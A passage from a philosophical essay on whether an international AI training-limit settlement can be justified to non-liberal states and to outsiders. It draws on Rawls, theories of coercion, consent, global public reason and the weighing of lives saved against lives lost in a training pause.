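A government that seriously violates human rights has lost any moral claim to terms that suit it, but its subjects still have a claim of their own. Rawls blames the leaders of outlaw states rather than their populations, so it would be strange if the leaders' crimes deprived everyone else of a justification. States negotiating with China would still owe a defence of the terms to a nurse in Chengdu or a Uyghur family in Kashgar, even though they would not have to satisfy the Communist Party's idea of justice. They could not justify giving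 the police better tools for finding Uyghurs in exchange for Beijing's signature.

### Principled agreement and truce

In practice, negotiators will pay most attention to governments whose cooperation they need. A settlement would achieve little without China, even if its government has no moral claim to acceptable terms. Kazanistan has that claim but, if it owns few chips, hardly any bargaining power. Negotiators who confuse moral claims with bargaining power will tend to describe concessions to powerful states as respect for diversity and to overlook weak ones. It would be more honest to admit that China gets a veto because the settlement needs its cooperation, and to give Kazanistan the fair hearing it deserves.

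If a powerful state joins only because the balance of power makes joining advantageous, the settlement is a modus vivendi, or truce, for that state. Rawls wants peoples to keep their agreements for better reasons. He expects peoples to trust one another more as they see that the others comply and intend to comply, until they value the rules for their own sake. According to Herr, some readers think Rawls tolerates decent peoples merely as allies against outlaw states. Herr rejects this reading, pointing out that Rawls explicitly denies that peace among peoples can only be a modus vivendi.

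A truce that states keep only for advantage needs more inspection than a settlement they also think it wrong to break. Let *G* be what a state expects to gain by secretly breaking the training limit, *p* the chance that inspectors catch it, and *L* what it loses if they do. A state that cares only about advantage complies while *G* < *pL*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the chance of detection must be above 25 per cent. If *G* doubles to 20, it must be above 50 per cent. Now suppose the state also thinks it wrong to break a fair agreement, and gives that a weight *C* of 6 whether or not anyone finds out. It then complies while *G* < *pL* + *C*, so the chance of detection need only be above 10 per cent in the first case and 35 per cent in the second. The numbers are invented, but any positive *C* reduces the inspection needed.

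This matters more for AI than for many other technologies because the balance can change quickly. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, after five years a secret project would need less than half a per cent of the original computation, and its data centre would be much easier to hide. Parties to a truce would have to keep reassessing whether complying was still in their interest. They would also treat honest mistakes, such as registering a cluster late, as possible signs of cheating.

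Truces can still last. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, remained in force for 30 years, through several serious crises. The United States withdrew in 2002 after deciding that missile defences would serve its security better. Evidently a liberal democracy can treat an agreement as a truce too, so the problem is not limited to states that fail Rawls's tests.

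Fear of AI could make a settlement more stable than an ordinary truce. A government that expects superintelligence to kill its own population gains nothing by building it first, however weak its rivals become. In that case *G* is negative, and the government has a reason to comply even without inspectors. But this reason depends on its beliefs about the danger. If its scientists announced that they could control such a system, the fear would fade and the government would again see a reason to build it first, perhaps within weeks.

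Rawls compares how peoples come to value shared rules with how societies came to accept religious toleration, slowly and at first reluctantly. Catholics and Protestants in Europe often put up with each other only because neither could win, and many of their descendants came to think persecution wrong. An AI truce could develop in the same way, but only if states could later defend its terms on principle. States might come to respect a rule against dangerous training and keep it when they no longer had to, but they would have much less reason to respect a rule that let two governments rewrite everyone else's obligations.

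## Whether coercion across borders needs justification to those coerced

An AI settlement would put pressure on parties that stand in three different relations to those applying it. Saudi police might close an unregistered data centre in Riyadh and arrest its owner. Brazil might join, train a forbidden system, and lose its supply of chips until it stopped. The members might also refuse to sell chips to India, which had never joined, and threaten "further measures" if India built what clause 1 forbids. The owner in Riyadh lives under a government that claims authority over everyone in its territory, and Brazil promised to keep to the training limit. India made no such promise, and no member has authority over it.

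The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls coercion the standard object of public justification. If the settlement's members coerce India, they may therefore owe Indians a justification even though India is outside the settlement. Whether they owe one depends on what coercion is and why it needs justifying.

### When withholding chips is coercive

Arresting the owner of the data centre is coercion on any definition. In *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, Valentini uses "narrow coercion" for the usual definition, in which one agent forces another to do or refrain from something through a command backed by a threat of sanctions. A robber with a gun and a state with a criminal code both do this. The members would also be coercing Brazil in this sense, even though it had agreed to the penalties in advance. Brazil's agreement helps to justify the coercion but does not remove it, just as a thief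 who voted for the law against theft is still imprisoned by force.

India is the hard case because "Join, or we sell you no chips" is a command with a penalty attached only if losing a supplier counts as a penalty. It would if India had bought chips freely for years, but if India had never been able to buy any, the same words would sound more like the offer of a reward. Some philosophers settle the matter by asking what India has a right to. On their view, withholding chips is coercive only if the seller had a duty to sell them. Valentini objects that on such a "moralised" baseline a justly imprisoned criminal has not been coerced. We would also have to know whether a measure was just before we could call it coercive, so we could no longer use coercion to identify which measures need justifying.

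Valentini therefore proposes a wider notion, "interactional coercion". A coerces B if A foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints on B's freedom, compared with the freedom B would have had if A had not intervened. A need not issue a command or intend the result. If Nvidia wanted to sell chips to an Indian company and the American government forbade it, the government would be coercing that company, whether or not it demanded that India join the settlement. If Nvidia simply preferred other customers, the Indian company would lack a seller, but nobody would have coerced it.

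The immigration debate offers another test. In *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010), David Miller argues that border controls prevent people from doing something without coercing them. For Miller, coercion normally means compelling a particular action. A state that keeps someone out, as Mendoza (2020) explains in *Crimmigration and the Ethics of Migration*, rules out one act and leaves their other options open. Abizadeh (2010), in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion*, replies by varying one of Miller's own examples. Suppose Jane threatens to kill Peter if he goes to a certain Thai restaurant. Peter can eat anywhere else, but Jane has surely coerced him. Abizadeh thinks a threat meant to prevent an action is coercive if it is a threat of physical force or leaves the person without enough good options.

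On Miller's distinction, a ban on selling chips for giant training runs only prevents something, whereas telling India to "join or go without" pushes it into one particular act and looks coercive. On Abizadeh's test, however, an embargo coerces ordinary Indians only if it leaves them with too few good options, because the threats of force it involves are against exporters and smugglers, not them. That could happen if every major supplier had joined the settlement and India's hospitals and banks ran on AI. A threat to bomb an Indian data centre would be coercive whatever options remained.

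Valentini's definition of coercion is very broad. It covers a country that buys up half a year's output of chips, since that country knowingly limits what others can do. But clause 3 goes well beyond ordinary competition, because the suppliers would act together to change what India does and would leave it nowhere else to buy. That is enough power for Indians to ask what justifies it, whether or not we call it coercion.

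### What states owe the outsiders they coerce

Michael Blake and Thomas Nagel, writing about economic equality, think that a state's coercion of its own residents has special moral consequences. Blake argues that a state's laws settle who owns what and which contracts are valid, so the state owes the people under those laws a justification for how much less some of them have than others. Nagel adds that a state makes its laws in its citizens' name and expects them to uphold those laws. Both conclude that egalitarian justice stops at the border, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013). Nagel goes further, holding that we have only humanitarian duties to people beyond it.

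Abizadeh (2007), in *Cooperation, Pervasive Impact, and Coercion*, objects that states constantly coerce foreigners by keeping them out. Blake replies that each form of coercion needs its own form of justification. This seems right, and it would let Indians demand reasons for an embargo without giving them a right to an equal share of the profits from AI. The parties to the settlement might have a right to more than Blake expected foreigners to have. A settlement that decided who may own large amounts of computing power would help set the terms of production across the world, which is much of what Blake finds special about domestic law.

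Nagel's answer is less satisfactory. He thinks a state owes foreigners no justification for its immigration rules, because it enforces the rules without asking foreigners to accept them. Abizadeh calls this perverse, since a tyrant could then escape the demands of justice by relying on force alone. Valentini makes a similar point about a highwayman, who does not claim to act in his victim's name and still has much to justify. If Nagel's principle applied to clause 3, the members could avoid having to justify themselves by being brutal. They would owe India reasons if they asked it to accept the training limit, but not if they disabled its data centres without asking.

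Abizadeh's own position is more demanding. *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (Abizadeh 2008) starts from personal autonomy, which requires the mental capacity to form plans, enough worthwhile options, and independence from other people's will. Coercion always invades independence, however many options it leaves. Liberals therefore require that everyone subject to coercion could accept it as a free and equal person. Democrats, as Abizadeh understands them, also require that those people actually take part in making the rules. Abizadeh concludes that foreigners must have a say in border controls because those controls coerce them.

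The liberal and democratic tests could give different results for an AI settlement. The two-member council in the draft halt might make only rules that Indians had good reason to accept, which would satisfy the liberal test. But it would still resemble an enlightened autocrat, whose laws fail the democratic test no matter how just they are.

Abizadeh addresses people who are already democrats. The American government could not easily dismiss the argument, but the Saudi government could, and it would be awkward for the Saudi government to demand a voice that it denies its own subjects. Some critics also think Abizadeh gives too many people a say. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* limits the claim to people involuntarily and indefinitely subject to a state's coercion. That might exclude a traveller whom border guards turn away once. It would include people living under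 an embargo with no end date, if the embargo is coercive at all, so even this narrower principle supports giving Indians a say.

### Coercion without a single coercer

It may be hard to say which government is coercing India. India could buy chips elsewhere if only American firms refused to sell to it, but not if Taiwanese, South Korean and Chinese firms refused too. Even then, no single government would have closed off every option. Valentini's concept of "systemic coercion" covers such cases. A system of rules is coercive if it foreseeably and avoidably places more than trivial constraints on some agents' freedom, compared with their freedom without that system. Everyone who supports the system by following its rules shares responsibility for it, just as people who owned no slaves but followed the rules of a slave society shared responsibility for that system. A small member of the settlement,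 such as New Zealand, would therefore share responsibility for the constraints on India and could not simply refer India's complaint to the United States.

Whether the settlement makes India less free depends on what would happen without it, which is open to argument. It restricts India compared with a world in which everyone could buy chips and nobody built anything dangerous, but it leaves Indians much freer than they would be if an uncontrolled AI killed a billion people. Valentini accepts that there may be several plausible baselines, and counts a system as coercive if some agents would be freer without it. By that standard, calling a settlement coercive is not a criticism of it, since even a democracy coerces a would-be dictator. The democracy owes him a justification, but one that is easy to give.

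The same reasoning applies to countries that refuse to join. Valentini follows Kant in thinking that people who cannot avoid affecting one another restrict each other's freedom even before they share a common authority, and may need one to make those restrictions fair. A country that trained a system with a serious chance of killing people abroad would foreseeably and avoidably impose that risk on them. The members can therefore ask India to justify the risk, just as Indians can ask them to justify the embargo.

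### Gaus and Quong on why coercion needs justifying

Gerald Gaus would extend the demand for justification furthest of these philosophers. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he applies the test of sufficient reason to moral rules as well as laws. Everyone in the practice that a rule governs must have sufficient reason to accept it. That practice may cover one society or, in words Samuel Director quotes in *Global Public Reason, Diversity, and Consent*, "a cosmopolitan community". A worldwide training limit governs everybody who might train a system, so it would need justification to Indians and Saudis as much as to Americans. Each would compare it with having no rule at all, and a single person with good reason to prefer no rule could block it.

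This veto is powerful, but it belongs to individuals, so the Saudi royal family could not use it on everyone's behalf to protect its own power. People who accept the evidence of danger would have little reason to veto the limit, but those who reasonably doubt that evidence could still do so.

Jonathan Quong agrees that coercive laws need public justification but denies that coercion explains why. He ties public reason to the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, whose members want to live together on terms that each can accept. If coercion itself created the need for public justification, police would have to find reasons that a man would accept before forcibly stopping him from killing his neighbour, and hardly anyone thinks they must.

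Quong's approach also suggests that members of a settlement owe one another more than they owe strangers, because they would share a council, inspectors and the gains from permitted systems. Trade alone seems too weak to count as cooperation of this kind. Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks that we would hardly think of the prehistoric Beaker Folk as forming one cooperative enterprise with their trading partners.

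But cooperation cannot be the whole explanation either. If it were, the founders could exclude India from the negotiations, impose an embargo, and then say they owed India no reasons because it was not cooperating with them. That would repeat Nagel's mistake. It seems better to use both ideas. Countries that share in the settlement owe each other terms that all of them can accept as fair. Countries that put pressure on an outsider owe its people a justification for that pressure, but need not persuade them that the rest of the settlement is a good idea.

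### What a signature can justify

Governments often answer such worries by pointing to signatures, and a signature does change a good deal. It makes foreign inspectors lawful visitors rather than intruders. It also lets other countries rely on the promise, perhaps by giving up a system of their own, and so gives them grounds for complaint if the signatory cheats. Helping to write the rules also makes enforcement easier to justify. In reply to an example of Miller's, Abizadeh points out that a householder does not have to justify the law of trespass to each intruder. Democracy requires only that people subject to the law had a say in making it. Similarly, if Brazil helped to write the rules on inspection, the inspectors would not have to justify those rules again on arrival.

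Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state expressly accepts them in writing. India would therefore have no treaty obligation to obey clause 1. Clause 3 gets around this rule without breaking it, at least for chips, because the members would only be promising one another not to sell them. India would remain legally free to exceed the limit, but the members would not sell it chips if it did.

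A training limit could still come to bind India as customary international law, which binds non-parties too, if nearly all states observed it for long enough and regarded it as law. A state that had objected persistently from the start could usually claim an exemption.

The convention also makes a treaty void if one state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The standard example is from March 1939, when Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, signed his country over to German control after Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of African, Asian and Latin American states wanted to include economic and political pressure. Western governments feared that this would put too many treaties in doubt, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure.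 An AI settlement would therefore be valid even if a state signed it because it could get chips no other way.

Legal validity does not show that a state had a real choice. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that states cannot realistically opt out of the World Trade Organization, because they would lose access to global markets. They infer that its rules affect citizens directly, and that citizens cannot simply blame their own governments for having joined. Leaving the draft halt would be even harder, because a state must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. When leaving is that hard, a state's membership is weak evidence that it accepts the terms.

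It is even harder for a state's signature to justify rules that did not exist when it signed. By default, a treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. An amendment to the UN Charter, for example, binds every member once two thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. The draft halt has a provision of this kind that lets its two founders amend the terms for everyone, so the other states that sign come close to accepting in advance whatever terms the founders later choose.

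### Director's dilemma

If signatures prove so little, defenders of a settlement may appeal instead to what people would accept under better conditions. Director argues that this fails too. The argument targets a world state founded on global public reason, but it would also threaten any arrangement said to have everyone's acceptance.

Director holds that public reason, as a descendant of social contract theory, must rest on either hypothetical or actual consent. Hypothetical consent can bind a real person only if the idealised person who gives it resembles the real one. But an Iraqi Muslim and an American radical feminist disagree so deeply about justice that a theorist can make idealised versions of them agree only by removing some of their most important beliefs. Those versions would be too unlike the real people for the agreement to bind them.

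Actual consent doesn't solve the problem either. Nobody can ask billions of individuals, so representatives have to consent for them. Director thinks representatives can do so only if the people have authorised them, as Catholics authorise the Pope by believing in the papacy and citizens authorise politicians by electing them. Non-democratic countries would therefore have no voice in a global state that still coerced them. They would have little reason to support it, and it would soon become unstable. Director counts 85 of 192 countries as excluded, or 44 per cent. The share may be higher, because the survey behind the figure covered only 167 states and territories, and 85 is 51 per cent of those.

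The dilemma is less of a problem for an AI settlement than for a world state. Director's parties have to agree on principles of justice, whereas under clause 1 the Iraqi and the American need to agree only on a limit to AI training. Director considers whether global public reason could support a looser federation, but objects that principles thin enough for everyone to accept would give no practical guidance. A training limit is a counterexample, since it is thin but very precise. The objection is more convincing for clause 5, where a list of values vague enough for everyone to accept might prohibit nothing.

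Director also expects consent both to show that the terms are justified and to make people willing to keep them, but one is possible without the other. The Saudi government could send delegates, argue over the rules and promise to keep them. That would help to make the settlement stable, but the other parties would still have to ask whether ordinary Saudis had sufficient reason to accept the terms. Director overlooks this possibility by assuming that a government that cannot consent for its people must also stay out of making the rules.

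Someone still has to identify the reasons ordinary Saudis have, and foreign philosophers may guess badly. Afnan's *Globalisation, Legitimacy and Public Deliberation* offers a better way to find out. Afnan argues that legitimacy should come from dialogue between the world's value systems, and suggests "oneness" as a value likely to emerge from it. Afnan rejects both the search for neutral principles that stand above these systems and a competition among them, in which liberalism or the Chinese idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven") would supply the principles for everyone.

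This replies to Director, who takes people's beliefs as given and asks how many a theorist would have to remove. In a dialogue, people revise their own beliefs for reasons they can recognise, so any agreement they reach is an agreement among actual people. Afnan also insists that a theory of global legitimacy must allow rules on shared problems. It would fail if it endorsed the answer a Brazilian president gave to a foreign reporter's question about deforestation, that the Amazon was Brazil's. A government with a dangerous data centre could not end the discussion by saying that the data centre was its own, either.

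But dialogue is slow, and it needs people who can speak freely. China and the Gulf monarchies have imprisoned some of the people the rest of the world would most need to hear. If the danger is close, governments may also have to impose a training limit before much of the dialogue has happened. Later discussion could support keeping, changing or dropping the limit, which is a good reason to include a review date in any settlement made in a hurry.

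### Standards for institutions

Some writers on global institutions do not require universal acceptance at all. Allen Buchanan, the critic of Rawls, and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a standard of this kind in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They do not think state consent is enough, because many governments fail to represent their people and weak states often cannot afford to refuse. They also think that worldwide democracy is out of reach for now. They would instead judge an institution by several criteria:

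* Democratic states continue to consent to it.
* It does not persistently violate basic human rights.
* It provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no practicable alternative would do much better.
* Its conduct matches its stated goals and procedures.
* Outsiders can get the information they need to judge it, and can challenge the terms on which it answers for its conduct.

Buchanan and Keohane weigh these criteria together and do not require an institution to meet each one in full, so an institution can be legitimate even if some states reject it. The draft halt would do well on benefits if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe and only a worldwide limit would work. It would do badly on accountability because its council can ignore the other parties' recommendations.

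Independent scientists would have to judge whether the limit was still necessary, but the draft's ban on research could also make some of the relevant experiments a crime. The scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly established in 2025 could help, but only if the council gave it access to otherwise secret work.

A Chinese official would probably object to the special weight that Buchanan and Keohane give to democracies. Their reason is that a government that does not answer to its people cannot pass on their consent. Yet China would be one of the two founders of the draft halt, and under this criterion its agreement would add nothing. Most of the other criteria are easier to defend to non-liberal states. Any government that has to admit foreign inspectors has reason to want them to stick to their stated purpose and explain what they do.

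Eva Erman and Markus Furendal set a more demanding standard in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022). They criticise the habit of judging AI governance only by its results. They argue that its legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum in how decisions are made, and that much existing global AI governance falls short. The draft halt would almost certainly fall short too, as would Forethought's project, in which most of the world's population would have hardly any influence.

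That criticism of both plans is fair, but if the danger is real and near, governments may have to choose between arrangements that all fail the test. Buchanan and Keohane's standard is more useful for that choice because an arrangement can meet it to a greater or lesser degree. A council with rotating seats for other regions would meet it better than a council of two, even if neither was democratic.

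Buchanan and Keohane think that people subject to a legitimate institution have a reason to comply that does not depend on agreeing with each rule, and that others have a reason not to interfere. Legitimacy in this sense would not give the members a right to command India. India could then be within its rights to stay out of a legitimate settlement, but still do wrong if it smuggled chips out of member countries or paid their scientists to break the training limit at home.

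## Which reasons for an AI settlement all sides could share

An AI settlement would need a justification that Americans, Indians and Saudis could all accept. An appeal to individual freedom might persuade a Canadian but not an official in Kazanistan, Rawls's imaginary example of a decent non-liberal society. But a justification that used only ideas every society accepts might be too vague to support any particular rule.

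### Too thick or too thin

The reasons that global public reason permits should be rich enough to settle problems that cross borders, and they should respect the variety of outlooks in the world. Afnan (2023), in *Global public reason*, argues that every existing account fails one of these requirements. Some can settle such problems but are too "thick", because they contain more liberalism than most of the world shares. Others respect the variety of outlooks but are too "thin" to settle much.

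The thick kind, which Neufeld defends, applies the public reason of a liberal democracy to the whole world. A defender could say that freedom and equality fit many more worldviews than, say, the Confucian value of ritual propriety. Afnan replies that "oneness", the idea that each person's good is inseparable from the good of the whole, fits many worldviews too. Versions of it appear in neo-Confucian and Buddhist thought, Christian Neoplatonism and the southern African idea of *ubuntu*. People can accept it without joining any of these traditions, just as they can value freedom without agreeing with Kant. This broad fit is a good reason to let negotiators appeal to oneness, but letting them do so would not make freedom and equality more acceptable to societies that reject them.

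Rawls's Law of Peoples is Afnan's example of the thin kind. Suppose governments wanted a worldwide cap on carbon emissions, with penalties for countries that exceeded it. Rawls's first principle makes peoples free and independent, which suggests that each may choose its own environmental policy. The second requires them to keep their treaties but doesn't specify which treaties to make, and the fifth and seventh concern war. The duty of assistance applies once a society is in severe need, so it does little to prevent that need. Human rights look like a more promising basis for the cap, but Rawls's list is short. It would cover warming severe enough to cause starvation, but not the loss of species or a moderate rise in food prices. Afnan concludes that Rawls has no answer for harms that are less serious than violations of basic rights but too serious to leave to each government.

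A Rawlsian could say that letting each people do as it likes is an answer. Afnan compares this to a criminal code whose only rule is life imprisonment for murder. The code would be lenient towards robbers, but it would fail to serve the purpose of a criminal code.

Afnan treats Rawls's eight principles as a complete list of grounds for overriding a people's choices. This is unfair to Rawls, who expected peoples to add to the list, and they could presumably add a principle for the atmosphere. Brown (2010) also argues in *On the Public Reason of the Society of Peoples* that climate change already falls under Rawls's principles, because it threatens people's lives and subsistence and makes it harder for burdened societies to build decent institutions. But negotiators could not work out from either point how strict a cap should be when the harm is moderate.

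Extinction caused by AI would fall outside this gap, because it would end every people's independence and kill all their members, and no society's idea of justice treats that as a private matter for the country where it started. Many lesser harms from AI would fall into the gap. Suppose companies in one country used permitted systems to answer telephone calls more cheaply, and a million call-centre workers in the Philippines lost their jobs. Nobody would have committed aggression or violated a basic right, and there might be no humanitarian disaster. Afnan gives a similar example, in which a country devalues its currency for domestic reasons and workers abroad lose their jobs as a result. The training limit in clause 1 of the five-clause settlement is therefore easier to justify by Rawls's standard than any particular division of the gains under clause 4.

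Some people, however, think extinction is too improbable or too distant to matter. Rendall and colleagues quote the sceptic Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot conceive of. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This comparison shows that an unfamiliar danger can be real, but it doesn't establish that AI could cause extinction. Their stronger evidence is a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which was signed by many leading experts, a good number of them independent of the industry.

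Public reason can still work when people disagree about the size of the danger. Following Gaus, philosophers distinguish two ways the permitted reasons can fail to produce an answer. They are inconclusive when they support several answers without settling which is best, and indeterminate when they support none. Rawls expected inconclusiveness to be common, and a vote or a compromise can deal with it because every option has some support from permitted reasons. Indeterminacy is more serious because whoever decides must then rely on reasons that others had no duty to accept.

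One model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is a good example of inconclusiveness. A planner must decide whether to build AI that would speed up economic growth, in a world where higher consumption brings a higher risk of extinction. The decision depends heavily on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is above 1, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast the growth. If θ is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more, and the amount rises with the speed of growth. A Saudi and an American could disagree about θ without either relying on religion or liberalism.

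### Sorting the reasons

Scher and colleagues justify their draft halt by the risks of human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. A decent people could accept all three reasons without first becoming liberal. The same is true of only some of the other common arguments.

All sides could clearly share each people's survival as a reason for the settlement. They could also share self-defence, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Rawls permits self-defence against aggression, and a company that accidentally lost control of a system would not be attacking anyone. Self-defence applies more naturally against a government that planned to use superintelligence to dominate its neighbours. All sides could share basic human rights too. The right to life supports the training limit, and freedom from persecution supports the core of clause 5, on values.

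Individual autonomy is not a reason all sides could share. Joshua Cohen, in *Is there a Human Right to Democracy?* (2006), argues that neither the autonomous moral agency that Kantians prize nor duties imposed by God can be the rationale for human rights. Western critics who fear that AI will choose people's opinions for them therefore need to put the point differently in an international debate, and they could often restate it as a worry about whole peoples rather than individuals. Kazanistan's rulers might not care whether each citizen chooses freely how to live, but they would care if a foreign company's chatbot decided what the country's children believed about God.

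Cohen thinks that justice requires democracy everywhere, but he denies that anyone may demand it as a human right. He answers three objections. The first is that people really are free and equal. Cohen replies that people can reasonably reject a true claim, and that claims about divine creation would not become public reasons by being true either. The second is that all human rights depend on the idea of free and equal persons. He shows how Confucians and Muslims could support many rights without that idea. The third is that undemocratic countries suffer terrible evils such as famine. Cohen points out that during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, China also lacked a free press, the rule of law and any process that represented its people's interests, so it is hard to blame the absence of democracy alone.

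Lever (2017) remains uncomfortable with Cohen's conclusion, mainly because the debate exposes large gaps in our understanding of rights. Critics of AI-assisted dictatorship can still draw on Cohen's view that every society owes its members "collective self-determination", which requires a political process that represents their various interests, a right to dissent and appeal, and public explanations from the government. Rulers who can use machines to watch and police everyone have less need to listen to anyone. An American delegate could raise that danger in Kazanistan without asking it to hold elections.

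Some advocates of AI safety appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. According to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers events that would destroy intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second category could include an AI takeover that left humans alive but powerless. Decent peoples have their own reason to fear such a takeover, because they would lose their independence. But judging how much potential humanity would lose requires deciding what a good future would contain, and whether it is a loss if people who might have existed never do.

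Those questions have large practical effects. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives, and a pause in AI training would reduce the risk of extinction by one in ten thousand. In expectation, the pause would save 820,000 living people and 100 million future people. Anyone who counts both groups equally should accept up to 100 million deaths today for that reduction. A Catholic, a Confucian and a secular economist could each reasonably reject this conclusion. They might all accept a more modest reason, that a people wants its descendants to inherit its country. That reason is enough to count extinction as worse than an equal number of deaths spread across the world.

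### Whether lives count equally

Admissible reasons still have to be weighed against each other, and Jeremy Williams (2017) argues in *War and Global Public Reason* that Rawls makes this impossible. (A different Williams wrote *Beyond Democracy Promotion*.) The argument is about war, but it applies to any policy that saves some lives and causes other deaths.

Such a policy is proportionate if the harm it does to innocent people is not excessive compared with the good it achieves. To judge this, we need to know how much each life counts. Rawls requires decent peoples to protect everyone's basic rights, but not to believe that everyone has equal worth. On Williams's reading, a decent people could even punish the murder of a believer more severely than the murder of an unbeliever, as long as it protected both adequately. Because decent peoples may reasonably reject equal worth, nobody may rely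 on it when justifying a policy to them.

Williams imagines a liberal country defending itself against an outlaw state. An air raid would save a large number of its own civilians and kill a smaller number of the enemy's. If all lives count equally, the raid is proportionate. A decent third country thinks the liberal country's civilians are worth less, perhaps because they do not follow the true religion, so it judges the raid disproportionate. In an international debate, the third country is not allowed to cite its religion, and the liberal country is not allowed to cite human equality. Whether the raid is proportionate is therefore indeterminate, because the answer depends on how much each group's lives count.

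Rawls lists formal equality, the rule that similar cases should be treated similarly, among human rights. Williams replies that each society must be allowed to decide which cases are similar, since otherwise the rule would lead to equal liberal citizenship. That doesn't seem to follow, since Kazanistan could give all its members equal protection against murder and still keep its highest offices for Muslims. If Rawls had required equal protection of life, decent peoples could have accepted it without becoming liberal, and much of the problem inside each society would disappear. It would still be difficult to weigh the lives of one people against those of another.

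Williams considers a reply, suggested by Jonathan Quong, that the representatives of peoples in the original position could settle the question. They know they will have to judge proportionality and they want their members to be safe, so they might agree to count all lives equally. Williams answers that representatives of decent peoples want to preserve their society's doctrine but do not know its account of human worth. If they agreed to equal weights, they might later discover that they had contradicted the doctrine. Williams adds that they cannot simply put safety first, because the doctrine determines how far they want to protect each member.

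The reply succeeds more than Williams allows. A representative also does not know whose lives other peoples would discount. If each people may count outsiders for less, other peoples may count the representative's own people for less, and all decent societies insist that others treat them as equals. It would therefore make sense for representatives to agree that a member of one people counts as much as a member of another in a shared institution's decisions. Kazanistan could accept this as a working rule without changing its laws or its teaching about souls. Williams's objection still has force within a single country, because the rule would not settle how to weigh men against women or believers against unbelievers there.

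Equality among peoples does not directly imply deciding by the number of lives at stake, either. Williams points out that representatives who did not know their people's size would want a small people to have the same right to save itself as a large one. In a supreme emergency, that could allow a small people to kill more enemy civilians than it has members. A people facing ruin from a pause might claim a similar exemption. The representatives would have good reason to refuse, because an exemption from a training limit could endanger every other people.

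Another reply borrows from domestic politics. The philosopher Micah Schwartzman says that when public reasons run out, a country can wait for new ones, defer to someone better placed to judge, compromise, vote, or draw lots. Williams thinks none of these would help. No new public reasons about human worth are likely to appear, and nobody has privileged access to them. In a vote, the majority would impose its own doctrine, and a compromise between two doctrines would disgust everyone. Drawing lots over whether to support a war would be "intolerably cavalier".

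Williams is right that governments should not vote on what a person is worth, but they can vote or compromise on a policy without raising that question. If two governments disagreed about a ten-year pause, they might settle on five years with an exemption for medical research, and each could have good reason by its own standards to prefer this to no agreement. Waiting may also help more with AI than with war. New evidence could show that the danger from AI is so large, or so small, that the choice of policy does not depend on how much an unbeliever's life counts, even though evidence will not settle that question itself.

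### A pause that costs lives

Suppose a people has 100 million of the world's 8.2 billion inhabitants. A pause in AI training would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 percentage point. It would also delay new medicines, and as a result 10 million members of that people and 60 million people elsewhere would die. For simplicity, this example leaves out future generations.

Cutting extinction risk by 1 percentage point saves 82 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation. The delay leads to 70 million deaths, so the pause passes if all lives count equally. But only 1 million of those saved are members of the people in question, and 81 million are outsiders. Of those who die because of the delay, 10 million are members and 60 million are outsiders. If that people's doctrine counts an outsider as 0.4 of a member, the weighted total is 1 + (0.4 × 81) = 33.4 million lives saved and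 10 + (0.4 × 60) = 34 million lost. The pause then fails, even though both sides accept the same facts about AI and medicine.

More generally, let *r* be the cut in percentage points and *w* the weight given to an outsider relative to a member. With lives counted in millions, the pause passes when *r*(1 + 81*w*) is greater than 10 + 60*w*.

| Cut in extinction risk | Weight of outsiders at which the pause passes |
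|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None, even if outsiders count equally |
| 1 point | Above 0.43 |
| 2 points | Above 0.08 |
| 5 points | Above 0.014 |
| 12 points | Any weight, including zero |

If the pause cuts the risk by 12 points, it saves 12 million of the people's own members and loses 10 million, so even a people that cared nothing for outsiders would have reason to accept it. If it cuts the risk by only half a point, even a people that counted everyone equally would reject it. Counting everyone equally therefore changes the decision only for cuts of moderate size. That range is narrower in practice than in the algebra, because a people would reject a 2-point cut only if it valued one member above a dozen outsiders, and a society that did so would hardly be offering other peoples fair terms.

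Williams's objection is therefore most damaging when the pause would reduce the risk only slightly. If the pause would prevent a large danger, liberal and non-liberal peoples can agree to it while disagreeing about human worth. The case for the pause depends here on how much it would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable, but a pause that lowered it to 9.5 per cent would fail in this example at any weight up to equality. Governments that want agreement across religions and philosophies should invest heavily in finding out how much a pause would reduce the risk.

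The result at 12 points divides the world into only two groups, but some of the 10 million patients may be almost certain to die without the new medicines. No cut in extinction risk could make the pause good for them, so a doctrine that gave great weight to the sick might still oppose the pause. Some people would also object to weighing certain deaths against a chance of extinction by simple multiplication.

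In the 1-point case, the people has a serious complaint even if it values outsiders highly. One in ten of its members would die because of the delay, compared with fewer than one in a hundred people elsewhere. The other parties could meet this complaint without discussing human worth. Suppose they sent the people doctors and existing medicines and gave it early access to permitted AI systems, which reduced its deaths from the delay from 10 million to 900,000, but each life saved this way meant one more death elsewhere. The pause would then save 1 million of the people's members and cause 900,000 deaths among them. Among outsiders, it would save 81 million and cause 69.1 million deaths. Because the pause would save more lives than it took in both groups, it would pass whatever weight the people gave to outsiders' lives.

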